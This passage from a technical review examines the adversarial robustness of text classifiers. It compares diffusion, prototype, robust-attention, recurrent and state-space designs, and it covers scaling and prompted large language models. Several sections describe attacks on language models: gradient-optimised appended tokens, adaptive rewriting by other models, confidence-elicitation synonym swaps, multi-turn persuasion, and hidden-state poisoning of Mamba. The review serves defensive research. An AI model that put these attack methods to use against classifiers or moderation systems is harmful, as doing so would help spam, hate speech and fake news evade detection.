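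The other generative models were an autoregressive model, which predicts each word from those before it, and a masked language model, which learns to fill in 15% of the words, as BERT does in its first stage of training. The autoregressive model had two versions, one with the label before the text and one with the label after it. Kasa and colleagues then damaged the test texts by deleting random words or replacing them with random words from the vocabulary. They recorded how much damage it took to lower each model's weighted F1 by 10%. Weighted F1 is a measure similar to accuracy that allows for classes of different sizes.

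| Damage and model size | Discriminative encoder | Autoregressive, label first | Autoregressive, label last | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words deleted, 12 layers | 51.1% | 37.8% | 46.7% | 34.4% | 54.4% |
| Words deleted, 6 layers | 47.8% | 46.7% | 51.1% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Words replaced, 12 layers | 32.2% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| Words replaced, 6 layers | 37.8% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 32.2% | 34.4% |

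The diffusion model tolerated the most damage in three of the four tests, and the encoder did in the fourth. The diffusion model probably did well because it was trained to restore heavily damaged texts. Its advantage over the encoder was modest, at 3 to 6 points, and generative models as a group did no better than the encoder.

Random damage is also a much easier test than an attack, as Jin and colleagues' experiment with randomly placed synonyms showed. A model can tolerate losing half the words in a text at random and still fail when an attacker changes the two words its prediction depends on. Kasa and colleagues did not test their diffusion model against such attacks. They found that it gives all-or-nothing outputs instead of graded probabilities, which would also make it awkward to attack with TextFooler.

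The diffusion model also doesn't consistently have the best clean accuracy. Among the six-layer models, it was the most accurate with few training examples, but the encoder overtook it as the training set grew. Among the 12-layer models, the masked model was the most accurate with plenty of data. All the models started from random parameters, so the results show the effect of each design more clearly than a comparison with BERT would. However, the results may not hold for pre-trained models, which most developers use to build text classifiers.

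### Diffusion classifiers for images

The strongest evidence for built-in robustness from diffusion comes from images. Yuan and colleagues cite an early version of Chen, Dong and colleagues' *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2024) in support of their own model. Image classifiers of this kind add noise to the picture and ask a diffusion model to predict the noise once for each possible label, for example "car" and then "horse". The label that gives the lowest average prediction error wins:

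$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\bigl[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)\|^2\,\bigr].$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is the noisy image and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. The noise can mask small changes an attacker has made to the pixels. ROIC-DM does not add noise to the text, so the image results give little support to its design.

Chen and colleagues report that their classifier reached 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs under attacks adapted to it, 4.77 points above the best adversarially trained model at the time. They trained it without attacked images. This is better evidence than exists for any diffusion-based text classifier, because the attackers took the defence into account.

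*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) tests a similar image classifier. The classifier was less accurate on clean images than three conventional networks (89.4%, against 90.5% to 98.1%). It needed about 3,000 runs of a large diffusion model to classify one image, even with a shortcut that ruled out half the labels early. Its accuracy was 42.3% under PGD but 79.5% under AutoAttack, a set of attacks that is normally harder to resist. This reversal is possible because the attacks had targeted a different network, so the test measured only how well they transferred to the diffusion classifier.

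Early work on images also overestimated the robustness gained from diffusion models, according to a later evaluation cited in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). The models' randomness and heavy computation make them difficult to attack properly.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the best image classifiers on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, still rely on adversarial training. In that work, a conventional classifier learns from extra training images and internal representations supplied by diffusion models. The diffusion model is needed only during training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as one trained without it.

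## Experiments on other architectures: prototype layers, modified attention, and recurrent and state-space models

ROIC-DM replaces everything after the encoder in a conventional classifier. Other researchers have changed less of the model. A prototype-based network replaces only the last layer, and ProTransformer replaces one calculation that BERT repeats in every layer. The code for both is public.

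### Classifying by distance to typical examples

A prototype-based network compares each text with typical examples, called prototypes, that it learns during training. An encoder such as BERT turns the text into a list of numbers $e$. The network measures the distance from $e$ to each of $Q$ prototypes, which are also lists of numbers, and a final layer computes the label probabilities from those distances. The prototypes start as random numbers with no labels attached.

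Researchers had already found these networks robust on images. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, tested whether the same is true for text. Their training loss has four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 I - \lambda_3 S.$$

$L_{\text{label}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. If $e_1, \dots, e_N$ are the encoded training texts, $P_1, \dots, P_Q$ the prototypes and $d$ the distance, the other terms are

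$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \min_k d(P_k, e_j), \quad I = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_k \min_j d(P_k, e_j), \quad S = \frac{2}{Q(Q-1)}\sum_{k<l} d(P_k, P_l).$$

The clustering term $C$ pulls every training text towards its nearest prototype. The interpretability term $I$ keeps every prototype close to at least one real text, so that a person can see what it stands for. The separation term $S$ has a minus sign so that the loss falls as prototypes move apart, which prevents duplicates.

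Using distances helps against attacks because an edit that moves the encoded text by $s$ changes its Euclidean distance to any prototype by at most $s$. Suppose a review is encoded as $(3, 4)$, the positive prototype is at $(3, 3)$ and the negative one is at $(0, 0)$. The distances are 1 and 5, so the positive prototype leads by 4. An edit that moves the encoding by less than 2 in any direction changes each distance by less than 2, so it cannot overturn that lead. A move of 2.5 straight towards the negative prototype, to $(1.5, 2)$, still leaves a lead of 0.7. But the prototype layer does not limit how far a synonym moves the encoding, because the encoder runs before it.

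### How much the prototypes helped

Sourati and colleagues built prototype networks on three pre-trained encoders: BERT-Medium (a smaller BERT), BART and Electra. They froze every encoder layer except the last, because training did not converge when they adjusted every layer. They did the same in the conventional classifiers used for comparison. They tested the models on IMDB, AG News and a nine-category version of DBPedia, against the attacks TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, TextBugger and DeepWordBug.

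They also tried 270 combinations of settings, covering five numbers of prototypes, two distance measures and three values for each of the three $\lambda$ weights. Their main results use whichever settings proved most robust, and picking the best of so many overstates how robust the method is. The next table therefore also gives the average over all settings.

| TextFooler's success rate | Conventional | Prototypes, best settings | Prototypes, average of all settings |
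|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BART | 76.5% | 62.2% | 76.2% |
| AG News, BERT | 88.8% | 70.5% | 82.1% |
| AG News, Electra | 87.9% | 70.2% | 80.0% |
| DBPedia, BART | 71.9% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| DBPedia, BERT | 61.3% | 41.0% | 51.3% |
| DBPedia, Electra | 75.3% | 35.6% | 46.5% |
| IMDB, BART | 100.0% | 73.1% | 88.5% |
| IMDB, BERT | 99.9% | 79.8% | 92.4% |
| IMDB, Electra | 99.3% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

With the best settings, the attack success rate fell in all 45 combinations of encoder, dataset and attack. The average over settings was also lower than the conventional rate in 44 combinations and equal in the other. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but on AG News and IMDB a typical setting gives much less protection than the best one. Even the best setting gives only modest protection. With an attack success rate of 70.5% on AG News, the BERT prototype network would classify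 about 27% of all texts correctly under TextFooler, compared with 10% for the conventional version.

On clean text, the two designs were within a percentage point of each other on IMDB, AG News and DBPedia. Sourati and colleagues conclude that prototypes don't reduce accuracy, but their results on the short reviews in SST-2 don't support this. Adding prototypes lowered clean accuracy there from 93.1% to 90.0% with BART and from 83.9% to 77.8% with BERT. The reported rise from 87.6% to 98.5% with Electra is hard to believe and may be a misprint, because nothing else in the comparison changed by more than about six points.

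### Transferred examples and adversarial training

In a second test, Sourati and colleagues attacked ordinary BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, kept the reviews and articles on which attacks had fooled all three, and gave the edited versions to the prototype networks. This measures resistance only to adversarial examples made against other models. They also used the test to compare the prototype networks with conventional classifiers trained on adversarial examples. The table averages the published accuracies over the three datasets and five attacks.

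| Accuracy on transferred examples | BART | BERT | Electra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 74.3% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| Prototypes, best settings | 78.3% | 77.0% | 83.6% |
| Prototypes, average of all settings | 70.2% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Conventional, trained on adversarial examples | 86.1% | 80.6% | 81.5% |

Adversarial training beat the best prototype network in 71.2% of the individual comparisons, and Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the extra data helped more than the architecture did. With Electra, however, the best prototype networks did slightly better on average. The training examples seem to have come from the same collection of attacks as the test examples, which would favour adversarial training.

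A typical prototype network did worse than a conventional classifier on transferred examples, although it did better under direct attack. This may be because direct attacks are scored by attack success rate and transferred examples by accuracy. A network with poor settings can misclassify many ordinary texts and still have a low attack success rate, but those errors lower its accuracy on transferred examples.

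Prototypes looked better on 148 edited SST-2 sentences from the AdvGLUE benchmark, whose developers used both software and people to filter out bad edits. With the best settings, accuracy rose from 29.8% to 50.4% with BART, from 42.0% to 51.1% with BERT and from 44.3% to 65.6% with Electra. The average setting was also more accurate than the conventional model each time. The sample is small, so BERT's gain is only about 13 sentences.

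### Clustering strength and the number of prototypes

The number of prototypes and the clustering weight $\lambda_1$ clearly affected robustness. Networks with only two prototypes were less robust, and beyond that more prototypes brought little benefit. A network with two prototypes has to choose among nine categories using only two numbers. A higher $\lambda_1$ made attacks more successful. Sourati and colleagues explain this by saying that tight clusters leave the encoded texts too little variety. The measurements they give in support are confusing, because the spread of distances around the prototypes is about nine times larger with strong clustering than with weak clustering. The choice of encoder, the distance measure and the other two weights had no consistent effect.

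The cost is low. Sixteen prototypes add about 5% to the training time and almost nothing to the time needed to classify a text.

Prototypes also give some insight into errors. In one DBPedia example, TextFooler changed a description of Saint Eigrad from "North Wales saint" to "street of North Wales". The two most influential prototypes had been ones near descriptions of people. After the edit they were ones near descriptions of places, and the label changed accordingly. But a reader might make the same switch, since the text now mentions a street. In another example, "Diocese of Barra" became "Bishop of Barra" and the network kept its answer, "place". The evaluation counts this as resistance, although the new title names a person. Sourati and colleagues checked the edits only with an automatic similarity score, which averaged 0.97 and evidently did not exclude either of these.

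They also had GPT-3.5 paraphrase texts from all three datasets, without searching for wording that would fool the classifiers. No classifier, conventional or prototype-based, lost more than two points of accuracy. Like Jin and colleagues' randomly placed synonyms, the paraphrases show that rewording rarely reduces accuracy much unless an attacker chooses the words.

### Replacing the average inside attention

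BERT, RoBERTa and many other language models are transformers, a design built around a calculation called attention. In each layer, attention updates a word's vector with information from the rest of the text. It gives word $j$ a weight $a_j$ and a vector $v_j$, and outputs the weighted average

$$z = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

In *ProTransformer*, Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that the weighted average of vectors $v_j$ with weights $a_j$ is the point $z$ that minimises the weighted sum of squared distances, $\sum_j a_j \|v_j - z\|^2$. Because the distances are squared, one vector far from the others pulls the average strongly towards itself. They measured BERT's attention layers on IMDB and found that attacks tend to produce such distant vectors.

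Their remedy is to minimise $\sum_j a_j\,\rho(\|v_j - z\|)$ instead, where the penalty $\rho$ grows more slowly than the square. The version that worked best stops growing altogether at a distance $\gamma$:

$$\rho(r) = \begin{cases} r - \dfrac{r^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } r < \gamma \\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } r \ge \gamma. \end{cases}$$

No simple formula gives the best $z$ for this penalty, so the layer starts from the ordinary average and improves it in a few steps, three by default. Each step takes a new average in which distant words count for less:

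$$z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \max\!\left(\frac{1}{\|v_j - z\|} - \frac{1}{\gamma},\; 0\right).$$

A word farther away than $\gamma$ gets a weight of zero and drops out.

For example, suppose four words have equal attention weights and, for simplicity, are represented by single numbers instead of vectors: 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. Their average is 1.0. If an attack changes the last number to 5.0, the ordinary average rises to 2.0. With $\gamma = 4$, the new calculation reduces this to 1.17 after one step and 1.13 after three.

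Hou and colleagues prove that no step increases the total penalty, but this does not guarantee that the label stays the same. The layer also cannot tell an attacker's word from an unusual word that matters. In "The second half of the film is dull", the vector for "dull" may well be the distant one, and reducing its influence would remove the evidence for the right label. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens often enough to lower clean accuracy.

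### ProTransformer's results

The new calculation uses an existing model's parameters, so it needs no further training. Hou and colleagues put it into a fine-tuned BERT and compared it with FreeLB and with training on attacked texts. In that training, they added 1,000 attacked texts per epoch, made with the same attack they used in the test. The last row for each dataset gives results for that training combined with ProTransformer.

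| Dataset | Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Ordinary BERT | 94.2% | 19.7% | 31.7% | 37.5% | 43.1% |
| AG News | FreeLB | 94.2% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| AG News | Training on the test attack | 94.1% | 42.1% | 56.1% | 42.4% | 62.6% |
| AG News | ProTransformer | 93.2% | 39.2% | 48.3% | 51.8% | 56.2% |
| AG News | Both | 94.0% | 56.8% | 60.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
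| IMDB | Ordinary BERT | 92.3% | 11.8% | 11.3% | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| IMDB | FreeLB | 93.0% | 25.1% | 19.9% | 40.9% | 42.0% |
| IMDB | Training on the test attack | 93.2% | 33.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| IMDB | ProTransformer | 93.5% | 22.1% | 44.6% | 55.5% | 56.3% |
| IMDB | Both | 93.6% | 42.0% | 55.3% | 60.8% | 61.0% |

On its own, ProTransformer is about as robust as FreeLB on AG News and clearly better on IMDB, except under TextFooler. It loses a point of clean accuracy on AG News and none on IMDB. The combination of the new layer and the training is the most robust model in every column, which suggests that the two correct partly different weaknesses. But it was tested with a defender who knew exactly which attack to expect, so its accuracy could be lower against an attack missing from the training data.

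The benefit depends heavily on the model. On AG News under TextFooler, accuracy rose by 28.3 points for ALBERT, 16.1 for DistilBERT and 11.4 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa gained only 1.8 to 5.4 points under the other three attacks. Clean accuracy rose slightly for all three models.

The loss of accuracy is larger on RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Hou and colleagues tried five values of $\gamma$ with DistilBERT. The figures under attack are for TextFooler with a minimum word similarity of 0.7.

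| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DistilBERT | 62.5% | 7.9% |
| $\gamma = 0.2$ | 63.3% | 9.4% |
| $\gamma = 0.3$ | 62.4% | 20.6% |
| $\gamma = 0.4$ | 56.0% | 28.2% |
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 55.6% | 20.2% |
| $\gamma = 0.6$ | 53.1% | 16.3% |

Setting $\gamma$ to 0.3 raises accuracy under attack by 12.7 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Gaining another 7.6 points lowers clean accuracy by more than 6 points, on a two-label task where guessing is right about half the time. In their summary of RTE results, Hou and colleagues list 63.3% clean accuracy beside 28.2% accuracy under TextFooler. No single setting in the table achieves both, so the summary appears to combine the clean accuracy of one model with the robustness of another.

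The extra steps also increase BERT's running time on AG News, from 6.1 milliseconds per text to 14.3 with three steps of the new calculation in each attention layer. That is still far less time than running a whole classifier dozens of times and taking a vote.

### Whether a plug-in layer is a patch or an architecture

ProTransformer has features of both the patches and the robust architectures that Yuan and colleagues contrast. A developer can add it to a finished classifier and remove it again, as with a patch. But any robustness it adds comes from how the model computes its answer, not from retraining the classifier or from filtering or rewriting the text. Yuan and colleagues claimed the same for ROIC-DM. PuRe, which subtracts a direction from the final word vectors, also combines the two, but it needs fine-tuning. The prototype layer is more clearly an architecture, since the network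 has to learn its prototypes before it can classify anything.

The label is a poor guide to whether a method has the faults that Yuan and colleagues criticise. ProTransformer needs no attack samples or synonym list, and its effect on clean accuracy ranges from a small gain to a loss of several points, depending on the task and on $\gamma$. The prototype network needs no attack samples either, but it protected most encoders less than adversarial training did. A developer would learn more by asking what information a method requires, how many ordinary texts it misclassifies and how long it takes.

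### Convolutional, recurrent and transformer classifiers under the same attacks

Architectures not designed for robustness may still differ in how easily attacks fool them. Lu and colleagues compared a convolutional network, BERT and an LSTM (a recurrent network that learns what to keep in memory as it reads). They attacked them with PWWS, TextFooler and LocalSearch, which looks for the most damaging replacement at every step and needs more queries than the other two. All attacks and defences used the same synonym set. Each cell gives accuracy after ordinary training, then after adversarial training that shifts word vectors within the region spanned by their synonyms.

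| Dataset and model | Clean | PWWS | TextFooler | LocalSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 88.7% → 83.8% | 2.3% → 70.0% | 5.8% → 71.6% | 2.0% → 69.6% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 87.4% → 83.5% | 2.4% → 72.4% | 8.2% → 73.5% | 0.9% → 70.1% |
| IMDB, BERT | 94.1% → 92.9% | 34.7% → 63.4% | 36.2% → 65.0% | 3.5% → 58.5% |
| AG News, convolutional | 92.0% → 91.1% | 57.2% → 87.0% | 54.5% → 83.9% | 52.1% → 83.1% |
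| AG News, LSTM | 92.8% → 92.9% | 61.4% → 89.0% | 59.2% → 88.2% | 55.3% → 87.3% |
| AG News, BERT | 94.7% → 94.5% | 71.8% → 86.7% | 70.1% → 85.9% | 50.2% → 83.5% |

After ordinary training, BERT seems much more robust than the other two models under PWWS and TextFooler. This advantage disappears under LocalSearch, where BERT's accuracy falls to 3.5% on IMDB and is the lowest of the three on AG News. The two simpler attacks missed many edits that fool BERT, so using either one alone would have made BERT look more robust than it is. BERT also differs from the other models in size and in its earlier training on unlabelled text, so even a lasting advantage would be weak evidence that the transformer architecture itself is more robust.

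Adversarial training affects robustness far more than the choice among these designs does. On IMDB under the LocalSearch attack, it adds 55 to 69 points of accuracy, whereas without it the models are within 3 points of one another. It also reverses the models' ranking, leaving BERT last. The training and the attack use the same synonym set, which probably inflates these gains.

On IMDB, clean accuracy fell by 4.9 points for the convolutional network and 3.9 for the LSTM, but only 1.2 for BERT. Much of that drop came from the training method. Lu and colleagues had noticed that 93.5% of attacked texts contain rarer word pairs than the originals. In one review, "impressed" was replaced with "stunning", which was more common in the training data (22 occurrences against 6) but had never occurred there next to the same neighbouring words. They therefore trained a second set of models on shifts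 towards rare word pairs, instead of shifts that raise the model's loss. On IMDB, the convolutional network's clean accuracy was then 87.6%, a drop of 1.1 points, and its accuracy under LocalSearch was 70.5%, slightly higher than before. Clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points for the LSTM and 0.8 for BERT.

The preference for rare pairs appeared in the combined results for six attacks on all three designs. This suggests that the weakness comes largely from the training data and that changing the architecture would not remove it.

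A model that reads letters or bytes instead of whole words has no dictionary of words, so a misspelling such as "artsit" no longer turns into the "unknown" entry. This gives no obvious protection against attacks that swap in synonyms, however. "Wondrous" shares few letters with "superb", so the model still has to learn that the two words mean nearly the same thing.

### State-space models

State-space models such as S4 can process long inputs with little computation because their memory update is linear. With the Growth Bound Matrix defence, S4 was far less accurate under attack on IMDB than a recurrent network.

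Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, compared five state-space models, but only on images. They fed each image to the model as a sequence of pixels, 1,024 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. S4, DSS and S5 use a fixed formula to update their memory. Mamba adjusts the formula to each input, and Mega adds attention. The table compares ordinary training with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images.

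| Model on CIFAR-10 | Clean: ordinary → TRADES | Under AutoAttack: ordinary → TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | 78.8% → 63.9% | 1.0% → 30.6% |
| DSS | 76.0% → 65.1% | 0.6% → 32.6% |
| S5 | 70.3% → 57.7% | 0.5% → 26.6% |
| Mamba | 72.6% → 60.9% | 0.4% → 29.9% |
| Mega | 79.1% → 71.0% | 0.8% → 37.5% |

None of the five designs is robust without adversarial training, which lowers clean accuracy by 8 to 15 points in all of them. Qi and colleagues conclude that only attention clearly improves both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. They argue that a fixed formula limits how much training can reduce the errors an attack causes, while an input-dependent formula such as Mamba's can let those errors grow out of control. Attention helps to limit the errors by rescaling the output, but it also made the model more prone to overfitting. With a different form of adversarial training, based on PGD, Mega's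 accuracy under a PGD attack peaked at 40.5% and fell to 30.7% by the end of training. A simpler scaling step gave a similar benefit without that decline.

The advantage of attention did not extend to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. After TRADES training, S4 kept 89.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Mega kept only 11.1%. After PGD-based training, S4 classified 99.9% of images correctly under PGD, but only 53.3% of clean images and 0.3% of images under AutoAttack. S4 had probably learned to exploit the PGD attack, since it was more accurate under that attack than on clean images.

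These results may not carry over to text. An image attack can change every pixel slightly, so a model that reads the pixels in sequence receives a small error at each of its 1,024 steps. A synonym attack instead makes large changes to a few words. The loss of up to 15 points is therefore not an estimate of the loss for a state-space text classifier.

A new architecture can also have its own weaknesses. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) shows that some short passages of text make Mamba lose information from earlier in its input.

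## Experiments on larger models and language models used as classifiers

Most of the text classifiers described so far have around 100 million parameters. Language models with billions of parameters are trained on far more text, so they might treat "wondrous" and "superb" as the same kind of praise. If size alone made a classifier robust, developers would not need an added defence or a new architecture.

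Developers turn large models into classifiers in two ways. They can fine-tune the model, often after replacing its output layer with a small one that scores each label. The result is a conventional classifier with more parameters. Or they can prompt the unchanged model by giving it the text with an instruction such as "decide whether this message is spam" and reading the label from its answer. Prompting needs no labelled examples. The service running the model often returns only words, so the attacker gets no probabilities.

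### Attack success by model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia helps isolate the effect of size because its developers pretrained every model on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives the lowest clean accuracy recorded for the smallest and largest models.

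| Task | What the model decides | Pythia: smallest → largest | Qwen2.5: smallest → largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% → 99.0% | 99.5% → 99.5% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% → 95.5% | 95.0% → 96.5% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% → 60.9% | 67.0% → 71.0% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59.4% → 68.8% | 66.8% → 71.0% |
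| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% → 99.5% | – |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% → 96.0% | – |

The main attack, GCG, is a white-box method that adds ten tokens to the end of the text and uses gradients to improve them over many rounds. The added tokens are usually gibberish that a reader would notice, but they leave the original text intact. Howe and colleagues also checked samples by hand to confirm that the correct label had not changed. Invalid examples are therefore less of a problem for their results than for those from most synonym attacks, but their results may not predict how the same models handle synonym substitutions.

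Larger models were more robust on only some tasks. On IMDB, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against the 124-million-parameter one. On WordLength, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. Howe and colleagues conclude that a larger model is not reliably more robust unless developers also train it to resist attacks.

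### Adversarial training at different sizes

Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect. Five rounds of training on attacked examples cut GCG's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that small models needed less computation in total.

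The protection depended on where the attacker put the extra tokens. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that uses a different search method to add tokens to the end of the text. When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving with further training. When GCG put them at the start, no model was reliably protected. These results partly support the complaint that defences assume knowledge of the attack, since the defender didn't need to know the attacker's search method but did need to know roughly where the edits would appear.

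### When attacker and defender both spend more

GCG's success rate rises smoothly as the attacker spends more computation on each text. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the computation, Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with a curve of the form

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^b \kappa^a,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and task. The left-hand side is the odds of success, so a 50% success rate gives odds of 1.

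On Spam, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining computation succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time (odds of less than 1 to 9). Pretraining the 11.6-billion-parameter model took about $2.1 \times 10^{22}$ calculations, so an attack of this strength on one email takes about $2.1 \times 10^{16}$ and the adversarial training about $2.1 \times 10^{17}$. On hardware that performs 100 trillion calculations per second, that is three and a half minutes per attack and 35 minutes for the training, which the defender does only once. If $a = 1$, the attacker would need more than nine times as much computation for every email to get back to a 50% success rate.

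However, the attacker gains if both sides increase their computation by the same factor. Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation the defender has used for adversarial training, with both on logarithmic scales. The slope was below 1 for every model size. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.5. If the defender doubles their computation, the attacker needs only $2^{0.5} = 1.41$ times as much to keep succeeding 2% of the time. If the attacker also doubles their computation, their success rate rises to 2.8% with $a = 1$. After ten doublings on both sides, it is about 40%.

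The attacker's advantage shrinks as models grow. On Spam, the curves for larger models moved towards the region where an attack takes more compute than the defence. If this trend continued beyond the sizes studied, defenders would eventually have the advantage. But part of the attacker's extra compute comes from running a larger model on every query, and the defender also has to run that model on every ordinary email.

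### Synonym attacks on larger fine-tuned models

In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used a white-box attack that replaces words with similar ones, which is closer to the attacks in earlier sections. They fine-tuned T5 and two families of models that predict text one token at a time, OPT and Llama, to write the label as a word. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack.

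| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60 million parameters | 84.8% → 12.6% | 90.8% → 24.2% | 86.1% → 36.1% |
| T5, 3 billion | 91.5% → 32.6% | 95.0% → 15.6% | 91.9% → 72.7% |
| OPT, 125 million | 86.2% → 66.4% | 88.1% → 74.1% | 81.5% → 60.4% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 94.3% → 80.2% | 96.6% → 78.7% | 94.6% → 77.5% |
| Llama, 13 billion | 94.7% → 82.4% | 96.3% → 81.2% | 93.4% → 76.9% |

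The largest OPT model had higher accuracy under attack than the smallest on all three datasets. On SST-2, the attack success rate also rose, from 15.9% to 18.5%, so the gain there came from higher clean accuracy. On the same dataset, the larger T5 model did worse under attack than the smaller one. Model family mattered more than size on the film reviews, where the smallest OPT model was far more robust than a T5 model with 24 times as many parameters. That OPT model is about as large as BERT, whose accuracy on IMDB falls to around 10% under TextFooler.

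Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, since T5 has a separate encoder and OPT and Llama do not. The attack may also have worked less well on OPT and Llama. On IMDB, it replaced 3% to 9% of the words for those two, compared with 7% to 14% for T5. Testing all three families with a second attack would help separate these explanations.

### Language models prompted to name a label

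Prompted models resist simple edits much better than fine-tuned BERT does. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. They then attacked the models with PromptAttack, which almost never succeeded. In this earlier method, a language model applies a fixed set of edits such as typos, synonyms and paraphrases.

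Their own attack also uses language models to rewrite the text, but it adapts to the target. The models infer what led the target to assign its label, revise the text accordingly and try again, up to eight times. The only output the attack needs from the target is the label.

| Attack success rate | GPT-4o: fixed edits | GPT-4o: adaptive rewriting | Llama-3-70B: fixed edits | Llama-3-70B: adaptive rewriting |
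|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 1.0% | 51.5% | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Second spam dataset | 0.0% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| Hate speech | 0.0% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| Fake news | 1.2% | 65.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Sultana and colleagues attacked only harmful texts that the model had classified correctly. The 51.5% success rate against GPT-4o on spam therefore means that its accuracy on spam under attack is at most 48.5%, and lower if it misclassified any messages before the attack.

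The success rates for adaptive rewriting are probably too high, because a language model judged whether each rewritten text kept its meaning. A rewrite that removes the insult from a hateful message also removes the reason to label it hateful. When Sultana and colleagues used a simpler version of the attack on Llama-3-70B, many of the rewritten texts contained only fragments of the original, yet the automatic judge had scored them as very similar to it. Human readers would have to label the rewritten texts to show how many successes are genuine.

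The near-zero success of fixed edits may also exaggerate robustness, since those edits were not chosen by watching how the target responded. TextFooler uses the target's probabilities to choose its edits. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) instead asks a prompted model how confident it is. The attack was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which were prompted to classify SST-2 sentences, AG News articles and yes-or-no questions. Keeping the synonym swaps that lowered the stated confidence produced more successful attacks, with fewer queries, than the best earlier label-only method. An attacker can therefore still get some guidance from a prompted model when its probabilities are hidden.

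Defences for prompted models can keep clean accuracy close to that of a fine-tuned BERT. *CluCERT* (2025), a smoothing method that classifies many altered copies of each text, had 91.0% clean accuracy on SST-2. It also had the lowest success rates for the TextBugger and DeepWordBug attacks among the methods compared.

### Longer reasoning

Newer language models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning made two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more robust. In many tasks with one clear answer, such as arithmetic, the success rate of attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though the models had no adversarial training for these tasks. On requests where people disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules, attackers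 could often find wording that worked however long the model reasoned.

Longer reasoning could plausibly help a model recognise "absorbing" as praise, but it can't settle the label of a review that readers disagree about. Zaremba and colleagues did not test this, because their only classification task used images. In their arithmetic tests, the attacker added a passage that the model had been told to ignore, which is closer to GCG's added tokens than to replacing a word with a synonym.

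Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, also found that longer reasoning made smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, more robust. When the attacker could see the reasoning, however, longer reasoning made them less robust. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tried to talk nine reasoning models out of their answers over several turns. Most were more robust than models without such reasoning, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

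There seems to be no published experiment that edits the words of a text and measures how a reasoning model's classification accuracy changes with reasoning time. There also seem to be no such tests on the frontier models of 2026. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B date from 2024, so Sultana and colleagues' figures may not hold for newer models.

### Parameters, pretraining data and the form of the answer

A large prompted model differs from BERT in at least three ways that could affect its robustness. It has more parameters, was pretrained on more text, and generates its label as words.

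The Pythia models give the cleanest evidence on the effect of parameter count, because they were all pretrained on the same data. Adding parameters helped greatly on IMDB but not at all on WordLength.

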